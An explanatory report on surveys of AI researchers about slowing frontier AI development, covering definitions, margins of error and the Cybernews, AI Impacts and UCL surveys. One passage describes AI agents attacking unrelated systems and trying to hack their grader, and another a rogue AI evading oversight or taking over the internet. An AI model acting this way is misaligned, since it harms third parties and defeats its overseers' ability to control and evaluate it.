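# The Cybernews survey on slowing AI development, and what other surveys of AI researchers show

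## What slowing AI development means, and how a survey measures support for it

In November 2026, Cybernews, an online cybersecurity and technology publication, reported on a survey of 103 AI specialists. Nearly four in ten wanted the developers of the most advanced AI systems to slow down, and most saw human misuse as the main risk. The value of these results depends on how the respondents understood "slow" and "misuse", who they were, and which answers were available to them.

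### Slowing, pausing, stopping, and preparing to slow

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A model at the frontier one year is an ordinary product a year or two later. A program that only reads X-rays is not frontier AI, however good it is, because it is not general-purpose. So a person can want frontier development to slow down and also want hospitals to adopt existing AI faster.

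A slowdown means that developers keep building frontier AI, but more slowly than they would otherwise choose to. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for one in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

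This definition is awkward because it compares the actual pace of development with one nobody observes. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems now do more of the work of building the next generation. If so, a company that kept to its spring pace would be slowing down, though many people would say it was carrying on as before. "Slower" can mean slower than today's pace or slower than the pace development would otherwise reach, and each respondent has to choose a baseline unless the questionnaire specifies one.

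A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier AI development. The best-known call for one is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Work on weaker systems could continue. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and researchers would have had no good use for the extra months. Because this objection is about timing, someone who shares it could consistently have opposed a pause in 2023 and supported a slowdown in 2026. This is one reason to check when surveys were conducted before comparing them.

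A stop is a halt to frontier AI development with no set end. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic believes people can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He gives no date for restarting. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues at length for slowing it. On a questionnaire that asked about all three, he would support slowing and oppose pausing and stopping.

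People can also want the means to slow AI development without wanting to slow it yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It argued that society may need the option to buy time, and that the tools for doing so do not exist. An employee could sign it while thinking the present pace was about right. The title of Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) misrepresented this request for tools as a request for the slowdown itself.

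Pollsters can also lose these distinctions by adding answers together. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development, which combines two quite different policies in one figure. CBS News separated them in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September 2026 poll of Americans, reporting that people wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

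Measured support for a slowdown depends on which answers count as support. Suppose that of 100 specialists, 20 want faster development, 35 the current pace, 30 a slowdown, 10 a pause and 5 a stop. Support is 30% if only those who chose a slowdown count, or 45% if those who chose a pause or a stop count too, and either figure could appear under the headline "AI experts want to slow down".

### Misuse and loss of control

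Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI, for example through cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or repression. Loss of control is harm from AI systems acting against their developers' or users' intentions in ways people cannot correct. If a fraudster has a model write convincing fake letters from a bank, that is misuse rather than loss of control, because the model is doing what the fraudster wants.

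The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, which Amodei describes, helps show why people worry about loss of control. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

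Both the public and experts use "misuse" more loosely than this. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that nearly 25% of researchers' written responses to a survey question about their concerns mentioned "malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" or "uncritical use". Few of these gave a specific case, so it was often unclear whether the writer had intentional harm in mind. A doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot is using AI uncritically but means no harm. If a respondent with that doctor in mind ticks "human misuse", the pollster will count them as worried about intentional harm, which they were not thinking about.

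Even with strict definitions, one incident can involve both misuse and loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths to catastrophe, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, and then gives a scenario that combines them, in which a rogue AI evades human oversight and develops biological or chemical weapons for "nefarious actors". The AI's escape is loss of control, the attack by the people who receive the weapon is misuse, and the catastrophe requires both. If a survey asked two specialists who believe this scenario to name the single main risk, one might pick misuse because people released the weapon, while the other might pick loss of control because a rogue AI developed it. The survey would then record a disagreement even though both specialists believe the same scenario.

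The choice of label still matters because the remedies differ. In Amodei's account, whether someone can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they understand what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A specialist who worries mostly about misuse might therefore prefer stronger safeguards to slower development. But safeguards also take time to build, so the same worry could lead a specialist to support a slowdown. Survey designers have to ask about risk and pace separately because they can't safely infer one answer from the other.

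### What a survey of experts needs

A survey of experts starts by defining its population, the group whose opinion the pollster wants to know. "AI specialists" could mean people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, engineers at frontier companies, or consultants who install chatbots for banks. These groups differ in what they know and what they stand to lose from a slowdown.

The pollster then needs a way to reach that population. Conference authors are convenient because conferences publish their names, so a pollster can invite all of them or a random sample. If the pollster posts a link on social media instead, there is no list of the people invited, and no one can tell who saw it.

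With a list, the pollster can also work out the response rate, the share of invited people who answered. The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 2,778 answered, or roughly one in seven. A petition has no real equivalent. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many people inside the companies support the request, but an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, feared losing their job, or never seen it.

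Finally, readers need the exact wording of the question, the answer options and preferably the order in which those options appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of experts on AI and US national security is an example of good practice. The Institute gave the dates on which it collected responses (April 30 to July 15, 2026) and devoted a chapter to the survey's design, the questionnaire and the recruitment of participants. It also helps to be open about a weaker method. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* describes itself as a "non-scientific canvassing" because the sample was not random. Such a canvassing can collect arguments and predictions worth reading, but its percentages describe only the people who replied.

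### The margin of error

Suppose the pollster draws names from the list at random and everyone drawn answers. Luck will still make the sample differ a little from the population. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for this luck, and for nothing else. For a simple random sample, in which every possible group of that size has the same chance of selection, it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

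where p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The quantity p(1−p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer. It is largest when opinion splits evenly and falls to zero when everyone agrees. Averaging over n people divides the variance by n, and the square root turns the result back into a share. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, about 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If the pollster repeated the whole draw many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the population's true share.

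If 400 respondents split evenly, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or 4.9 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 45% and 55%. The margin is 9.8 points with 100 respondents and about 2.5 with 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. The margin for a subgroup is wider because it depends on the number of people in that subgroup. If 25 of the 100 respondents work in industry, a figure for them alone has a margin of nearly 20 points.

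The size of the population hardly affects the margin of error when the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 400 gives about the same margin for 20,000 researchers as for 200 million adults. When the sample is a large part of the population, statisticians multiply the margin by √((N−n)/(N−1)), where N is the population size and n is the sample size. For a sample of 400 from a population of 1,000, this reduces the margin from 4.9 percentage points to 3.8.

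### What the margin leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone sampled answers. In practice, people choose whether to answer, which causes self-selection bias if those who do have different views from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers on the AI Impacts list. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions, thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and declined. One refusal makes little difference, but if many sceptics declined, the respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole. The bias could also run the other way if the most worried researchers declined because they thought the survey was a waste of time. The answers alone cannot show which happened.

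A modest difference in response rates can distort a survey's result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 specialists, or 30%, want a slowdown. If 15% of those 300 answer the survey and 10% of the other 700 do, the pollster receives 45 answers in favour and 70 against, and reports 39% support. The formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so the range just excludes the true figure. With ten times as many specialists and the same response rates, the pollster still gets 39%, but the margin falls below 3 points, which makes the wrong figure look more precise.

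The formula also doesn't account for who counts as an expert. If half of company researchers and 30% of academics want a slowdown, a sample with four academics for every company researcher will show 34% support, and one with the proportions reversed will show 46%.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to a survey of AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Those four in ten do not necessarily support a slowdown, because a researcher who is happy with the current pace can also object to "as quickly as possible". The result is therefore not equivalent to the Cybernews figure, even though the two numbers look similar.

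The same person can give opposite answers to two questions that look alike. For example, a researcher who builds translation software might say yes if asked "Is AI moving too fast?", because the teachers at her daughter's school no longer know how to mark an essay and laws are years behind. If asked "Should development be slowed?", she might say no, because she expects that only the careful companies would comply. These answers are consistent because the first question calls for a judgement about the world and the second is about policy. A colleague might say no to the first and yes to the second, finding today's pace bearable but wanting a slowdown before AI takes over AI research.

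The translator who answered no to the second question may well answer yes if it includes the condition "if all leading companies and countries did the same". The condition is realistic, since *Pacing the Frontier* gives competitive pressure as the reason that no company or country slows down alone. A pollster could therefore ask the same people three questions about the pace of AI in one survey and find three different levels of support.

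## The Cybernews survey of 103 AI specialists

According to reports of the Cybernews survey, nearly four in ten of the 103 AI specialists wanted frontier development slowed, and most named human misuse as the main risk. The exact percentages, question wording, answer options and survey dates are unclear, as are how Cybernews found its respondents, how many people it invited, and what jobs the 103 hold. It is also unclear whether Cybernews has published any of these details. Only a few head counts out of 103 fit the phrase "nearly four in ten", which narrows the range of possible percentages for that result.

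### The slowdown result

Each of the 103 specialists accounts for almost one percentage point, so "nearly four in ten" probably means 39, 40 or 41 people (37.9%, 38.8% or 39.8%). This report assumes the count is 40.

The views of the other 63 specialists are unknown, and they matter a lot. Suppose Cybernews offered answers ranging from "faster" to "stop", and 10 people chose faster development, 25 the current pace, 40 a slowdown and 28 a pause or a stop. Then 68 of the 103, or 66%, would want something more cautious than the current pace. Now suppose the only answers were "faster", "current pace" and "slower", and 35 people chose faster, 28 the current pace and 40 slower. Then only 39% would want more caution. Cybernews could have reported "nearly four in ten want a slowdown" in both cases.

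The result also depends on whether people with no opinion are counted. If 20 of the 103 answered "don't know", the 40 who wanted a slowdown make up 48% of those who took a position, nine points more than their share of all respondents. Pollsters report such figures both with and without the undecided.

A headline like "AI researchers favor slowdown" would overstate the reported result. "Favor" suggests a majority, but 40 of 103 is a minority. A slowdown may still have been the most popular answer, as it is in both invented examples, but a reader would need the full list of answers to know that. "Researchers" is also doubtful, because engineers, consultants and security analysts can all call themselves AI specialists. A claim about researchers would require a figure for researchers alone. If 40 of the respondents were researchers and 39% of them wanted a slowdown, the margin of error would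 be about 15 points.

### The misuse result

"Most" means at least 52 of the 103 specialists, but it could also mean 90. If it was 52, the result would be 50.5% with a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so even a perfectly random sample couldn't show whether a majority of AI specialists agreed. At least 62 people, or 60%, would have had to agree for the whole margin of error to be above half. It is therefore unclear whether the survey found a consensus or a nearly even split.

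The list of risks on the questionnaire also affects how many people pick misuse. Scientific American reports that critics say attention to speculative future scenarios distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and damage to privacy and labor rights. Many of these harms are neither misuse nor loss of control in the strict sense. For example, a bank's model might reject creditworthy applicants from one part of town without anyone at the bank intending it. A specialist most worried about such cases would choose "discrimination" if it were listed. If the only choices were human misuse and loss of control, the same specialist would probably choose misuse, since people at the bank decided to use the model.

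It also matters whether respondents could choose more than one risk. If they could, 70 of the 103 might have chosen misuse and 65 loss of control. Misuse would then rank first, but a majority would have chosen each risk. The answers could also depend on the period the question covered. Someone might reasonably choose misuse for the coming year and loss of control for the next twenty years.

The two results also don't show whether the people who worry about misuse are the ones who want a slowdown. If 52 people named misuse, all 40 supporters of a slowdown could be among them, or all 40 could be among the other 51 respondents. To settle this, Cybernews would have to publish a table showing how many of the people who named misuse also supported a slowdown.

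### Cybernews and the people it could reach

Cybernews publishes security and technology news and guides to consumer security products. It ranks antivirus programs and VPNs, which are services that encrypt a user's internet traffic and hide where it comes from, and reviews brands such as NordVPN and Bitdefender. Its news coverage goes well beyond computer security. In October 2026, for example, it published *Peter Thiel says evil can be "quite good" for progress* (Ancell, 2026), about remarks the technology investor made in an interview.

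Publishers of product rankings commonly earn a commission when readers buy through their links. If Cybernews does, that is much more relevant to its VPN rankings than to a survey about the pace of AI, although any publisher that depends on visitors gains from a striking result. It is not clear from its news coverage who owns Cybernews or who paid for the survey.

The Institute for Security and Technology was more open than Cybernews about a survey of nearly the same size. It questioned 111 national security experts and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the project. Readers can therefore consider whether the sponsor had a stake in the answers.

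Recruitment could have affected the misuse result. If Cybernews found its specialists among its own readers and contacts, many of them probably work in computer security. They deal with criminals who use software to break into networks, so they have good reason to put human misuse first. People who train large models might answer differently, because they more often see a model do something nobody asked for. It is much harder to guess whether such recruitment would raise or lower the slowdown figure. If Cybernews instead posted an open link to its survey, specialists with strong feelings about the pace of AI, in either direction, had the most reason to click on it.

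### The margin of error for 103 respondents

Assume for now that Cybernews drew its 103 specialists at random from some well-defined population and that everyone it drew answered. With a share of 39%, the formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 103) = 1.96 × 0.048 = 0.094

or about 9 percentage points either way. The true share of that population wanting a slowdown would then probably lie between 30% and 48%. The formula is an approximation that works less well in small samples, but here it does no harm. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 30.0% to 48.5% for 40 people out of 103.

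This range is narrow enough to exclude only one specialist in ten wanting a slowdown, and it just excludes a majority for the answer that 40 people chose. It is too wide for tracking opinion over time. If Cybernews surveyed another 103 people and support rose from 39% to 50%, the 11-point rise could be due to chance, because chance affects both samples and the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points.

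The true uncertainty is larger if the sample was not random, and there is no sign that it was. One reason is that respondents may come in clusters. Suppose Cybernews recruited about ten people from each of ten companies. Colleagues read the same memos and talk to each other, so their answers tend to be similar, and the tenth person from a company adds less information than the first. If the correlation between answers from the same company were a modest 0.1, the variance would nearly double and the margin of error would grow from about 9 points to 13.

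The people who didn't answer are a bigger problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods gives a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey. At that rate, Cybernews would have had to invite about 687 people to get 103 answers, leaving 584 whose views are unknown. Support for a slowdown among everyone invited would be 6% if none of those 584 wanted one, and 91% if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the answers alone don't rule them out, and any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer. With a response rate of 50%, the range would be 19% to 69%. That is still wide, but a reader would learn a lot from knowing the response rate alone.

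AI Impacts also compares surveys by whether the researchers tried to reduce or measure this bias, how openly they chose the population, and how many completed questionnaires they excluded. The 103 may be everyone who answered, or only those left after Cybernews removed some responses. Removing people who clicked through in thirty seconds would be sensible, but removing people who skipped the slowdown question would raise the percentage in favour even though the number in favour stayed the same.

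### The Digital Journal article

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported on the news site Digital Journal that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The article appeared in the same month as the reports of the Cybernews survey and covers the same question, so both may describe the same set of answers, but this has not been established.

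Both reports could be accurate. If Cybernews offered slowing and stopping as separate answers, and 40 people chose the first and 12 the second, then 39% wanted a slowdown and 52 of 103, or 50.5%, wanted a slowdown or a stop. But if the 40 already include everyone who wanted a stop, then fewer than half wanted either, and Sandle must be describing a different survey.

The emphasis also differs. Sandle's headline is about catastrophic risk and self-improving systems, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, while the Cybernews specialists mostly worried about misuse. This doesn't settle the matter, since misused AI could also cause a catastrophe and one questionnaire could cover all of these subjects.

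If the surveys are separate, chance in sampling is a poor explanation for the gap between them. If exactly half of all AI specialists favoured slowing or stopping, a random sample of 103 would contain 40 or fewer of them only about 1.5% of the time. The two surveys more likely offered different answer options or reached different kinds of people. Until someone can match the two questionnaires, it is safer to treat them as separate surveys and not add a 12% vote for stopping to the Cybernews result.

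## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers

Three years before the Cybernews survey, AI Impacts asked a much larger sample a similar question about pace and documented its methods. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run in October 2023, had 2,778 participants. Slightly more of these researchers preferred faster AI progress than preferred slower progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported the results in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final version in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

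### How AI Impacts found its respondents

The survey's population was everyone who published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. This leaves out most engineers and consultants, as well as company researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 of these authors. Messages to 1,607 of them bounced, and the 2,778 people who answered make up 15% of the remaining 18,459. Before the main survey, the team offered $50 to about a thousand randomly chosen authors and nothing to another thousand. The paid group answered substantially more often, so the team then offered everyone $50, which recipients could also give to charity. Payment brings in people without strong feelings about the subject,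 whom an unpaid survey tends to miss. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

The team worked from a list of authors, so it could check who had not taken part. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author on the list, and women were about 66% as likely. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. Those who did take part gave higher probabilities of human extinction than other respondents, so their lower participation probably made researchers look slightly less worried than they are. Cybernews could make similar checks only if it also had a list.

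To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, and no respondent saw all of them. That is why 2,704 people answered a question about the long-run effects of AI, 1,345 rated a list of worrying scenarios, and only 675 answered the question about pace. Refusals explain little of the difference, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A random subset of respondents fairly represents the rest, but the pace result is based on 675 answers, not all 2,778.

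### The pace question

The team asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the following five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally."

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
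| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

The shares come from AI Impacts, and the head counts are reconstructed from them. Grace and colleagues left out the 29 people who chose "other", which reduces the base from 675 to 646. The published shares correspond to whole numbers of people if the base is 646, but not if it is 675.

In total, 34.7% of respondents (±3.7 percentage points) preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster. The 3.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so chance alone could have produced the lead for "faster". Chance cannot easily explain why more than three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". About 80% of respondents wanted the current speed or one only somewhat faster or slower.

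The questionnaire had no option for a pause or a stop. Someone who wanted either would probably have ticked "much slower" or "other". Even if everyone who gave those two answers wanted a pause or a stop, they would be 60 of the 675, or 9%.

Because of the instruction about all projects, respondents did not have to worry that only careful developers would slow down. If Cybernews attached no such condition, its question was harder to say yes to and should have drawn less support for slowing. But its reported figure of nearly 40% is a little higher. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, or Cybernews may have reached more cautious people, but with a sample of 103, a four-point difference could also easily be due to chance.

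The instruction could also be read in a stranger way, with "all projects" including research on making AI safe. One of the main arguments for a slowdown is that it gives safety research time to catch up, and much of that benefit disappears if safety research slows by the same proportion. Someone who read the question this way might have answered "current speed" while favouring a slowdown of the kind that Amodei proposed in 2026. It is unclear how many respondents did so.

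The question is also about respondents' hopes, which may not match the policies they would vote for. A researcher might feel best about slow AI progress but not trust any government to bring it about. "Global AI progress" is also broader than frontier AI, so the answers aren't specific to the systems that a frontier slowdown would affect.

### How likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was

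The survey is best known for its figures on extinction. It asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher numbers. Grace and colleagues report that 38% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

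Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. This helps explain how researchers can take catastrophe seriously and still split almost evenly over how fast AI should develop. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 5% chance of extinction may want the benefits soon, or may think 5% is far too high a risk to hurry.

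A separate set of questions asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of three versions at random:

- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- Another version asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.
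- The last version was the general one with a limit of 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

The second result is odd because an extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than all kinds together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so the narrower event should still have received the lower number. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to picture. Whatever the reason, the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

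The forecasts of timing are even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A different random group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds nearly the same, but their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. For reasons like this, some researchers prefer not to use such surveys as forecasts at all. Responsible AI UK, in its account of a later University College London survey, values expert views for what they reveal about present worries.

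Answers about preferred pace are less prone to this problem, because respondents know their own preferences. Those answers can still change with the wording, and the team tested only one wording of the pace question.

### The scenarios that worried them most

For the 1,345 people who rated scenarios, the team described eleven things that might go wrong with AI and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

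| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

The scenarios about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers are clear cases of misuse. Deepfakes are usually misuse too, though people also share false information they believe. The opinion manipulation scenario could be misuse or loss of control, since its wording doesn't specify whether a person directs the manipulation. Inequality is neither misuse nor loss of control.

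Two other scenarios are similar to loss of control. In one, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals gain so much power that people make fewer of the decisions. Grace and colleagues rank the eleven scenarios from most to least extreme concern and place these two seventh and tenth, but more than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

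The order resembles the Cybernews result, with misuse ahead, but respondents rated every scenario separately and could be extremely concerned about all eleven. A 73% rating for engineered viruses therefore does not mean that 73% would have named misuse as the *main* risk if they had to choose. The ratings also mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be. A respondent could rate deepfakes a substantial concern because they already existed in 2023 and were certain to continue, and give an AI catastrophe the same rating because it would be terrible, however unlikely.

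The researchers agreed much more about safety research than about pace. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about safety research, 70% wanted society to give it more priority. Random assignment makes this group comparable to the one asked about pace, in which only about 35% preferred slower progress. At least 35% or so must therefore have wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress, so treating the 70% as support for a slowdown could be wrong for half of them or more.

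### The criticism of the survey

Soon after the preprint appeared, several researchers told Scientific American that the survey leaned towards alarm. Dietterich, who had declined to take part, objected that some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer given under that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions on extinction did not specify a mechanism, and agreed with other critics that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

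Other critics pointed to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its supporters see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the people who answer such invitations are mostly junior.

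Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was worth at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, and that she had written at length about the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct. In a longer defence in October 2025, AI Impacts reported that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the later questions. Half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. Among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or something similar was still 5%.

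That last check is the strongest, because people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it. But when many people give round numbers, the median can stay the same even if many answers change. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% while the median stayed at 5%. The less engaged respondents could therefore have answered differently from everyone else even though their median was the same.

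Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, adding them would reduce the share of respondents who put it at 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, which is no longer a majority but still close to half. The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a larger source of uncertainty, but they had less reason to stay away because of its slant, since the invitation gave little sign of one.

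Mitchell was right that senior researchers answered less often, but this seems to have made little difference to the results. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same as among all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those with twenty or more years in their field. Her point about the ethics conferences is harder to assess because nobody surveyed those researchers.

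Most of this dispute is about extinction, but it also bears on the pace question. If the survey attracted worried people, or made respondents more worried as they went along, it should have overstated the preference for slower progress. Yet "faster" still came out slightly ahead. The criticism is therefore no reason to think that a majority of these researchers wanted a slowdown in 2023, and some reason to think that fewer than 35% did.

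### What has changed since 2023

The respondents answered about seven months after the release of GPT-4, before the systems of 2025 and 2026 and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

The baseline has also changed, since "current speed" meant the speed in October 2023. If Amodei is right that AI progress accelerated drastically in 2026, someone who chose "current speed" in 2023 could ask for a slowdown now without having changed their mind. So could some of those who chose "somewhat faster", if progress has sped up more than they wanted.

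A repeat of the survey would help, and AI Impacts ran one in 2024. In its October 2025 defence, AI Impacts said the results were "coming soon". They were still unpublished in March 2026, according to comments on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a page where people bet play money on what the survey will find. The follow-up work published so far uses the 2023 answers. For example, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) studies how to combine the timing forecasts into a single curve, which has no bearing on the pace question.

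The team first asked the pace question in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Even the 2024 answers, if they are published, will predate the acceleration that Amodei describes.

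## University College London's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, less than a year after the AI Impacts survey, a team at University College London (UCL) asked a larger group of AI researchers a different question about pace: whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". About 40% disagreed and 29% agreed. The team also asked what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

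### Who answered

The team first published its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). A year later, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same answers in more detail. The pace figures in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (April 2025) also come from this survey. All three describe the same 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, so they count as a single piece of evidence about pace.

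O'Donovan and colleagues found people to survey through arXiv, a public archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They invited 99,516 authors and collected answers from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Posting on arXiv doesn't require acceptance at a top conference, so this population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed. It includes both theorists and people who study the uses of particular AI systems.

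Published response rates for the survey range from 4% to 7.6%, depending on who counts as having responded. The 7.6% covers everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people finished it, or 5.3% of those invited. The team excluded 1,058 of the finished questionnaires and analysed the other 4,260, or 4.3%. AI Impacts contrasts UCL's 4% with its own 15%, but its 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. A fairer comparison counts only people who reached the end, who were 5.3% of those invited for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts also says that the UCL team does not appear to have reported any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that there was probably some self-selection.

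The respondents came from more than 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK, and 71% had a PhD, though PhD holders range from new postdocs to senior professors. More than 75% worked in universities. Respondents in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. A sample with more company researchers might therefore have been more in favour of faster AI development, although someone can think the public worries too much without wanting AI sooner.

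Critics of the AI Impacts survey pointed to its funders, and readers can also ask who funded the UCL survey. It was part of a project called Public Voices in AI, which had public research funding. O'Donovan and colleagues write that they began with an interest in "democratising AI research", and their paper ends by recommending more public dialogue. This interest may have influenced which percentages they emphasised, but it is no reason to doubt the percentages themselves.

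### "As quickly as possible"

If about 40% disagreed with the statement about pace and 29% agreed, about 31% took neither side, slightly more than the share in favour of maximum speed.

Rejecting "as quickly as possible" doesn't necessarily mean favouring a slowdown, since people happy with the current pace can reject it too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 16% of respondents chose "much faster". If UCL's respondents had similar views and took the statement literally, around 84% should have disagreed. Fewer than half that many did, so many probably read it more loosely, as asking whether they favoured rapid progress in general.

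Anyone who wants a slowdown should reject the statement under either reading, so the 40% is better treated as a rough ceiling on support for a slowdown in this group than as an estimate of it. The ceiling is rough because the statement is about AI in general. A researcher who wanted slower frontier development but faster medical AI might have chosen the middle option and not been counted in the 40%.

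Most respondents who rejected developing AI as quickly as possible did not think its risks outweighed its benefits. Tech Brew reports that 54% of all respondents saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. Even if everyone in that 9% disagreed with the statement about pace, they would make up less than a quarter of those who disagreed. The rest saw at least as much benefit as risk, or had no view.

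The team asked respondents whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining the term, which usually means AI that can match or beat people at most tasks. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They may see little point in delaying something they can't prevent, or enthusiasm for the technology may make them both expect AGI and want it soon. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

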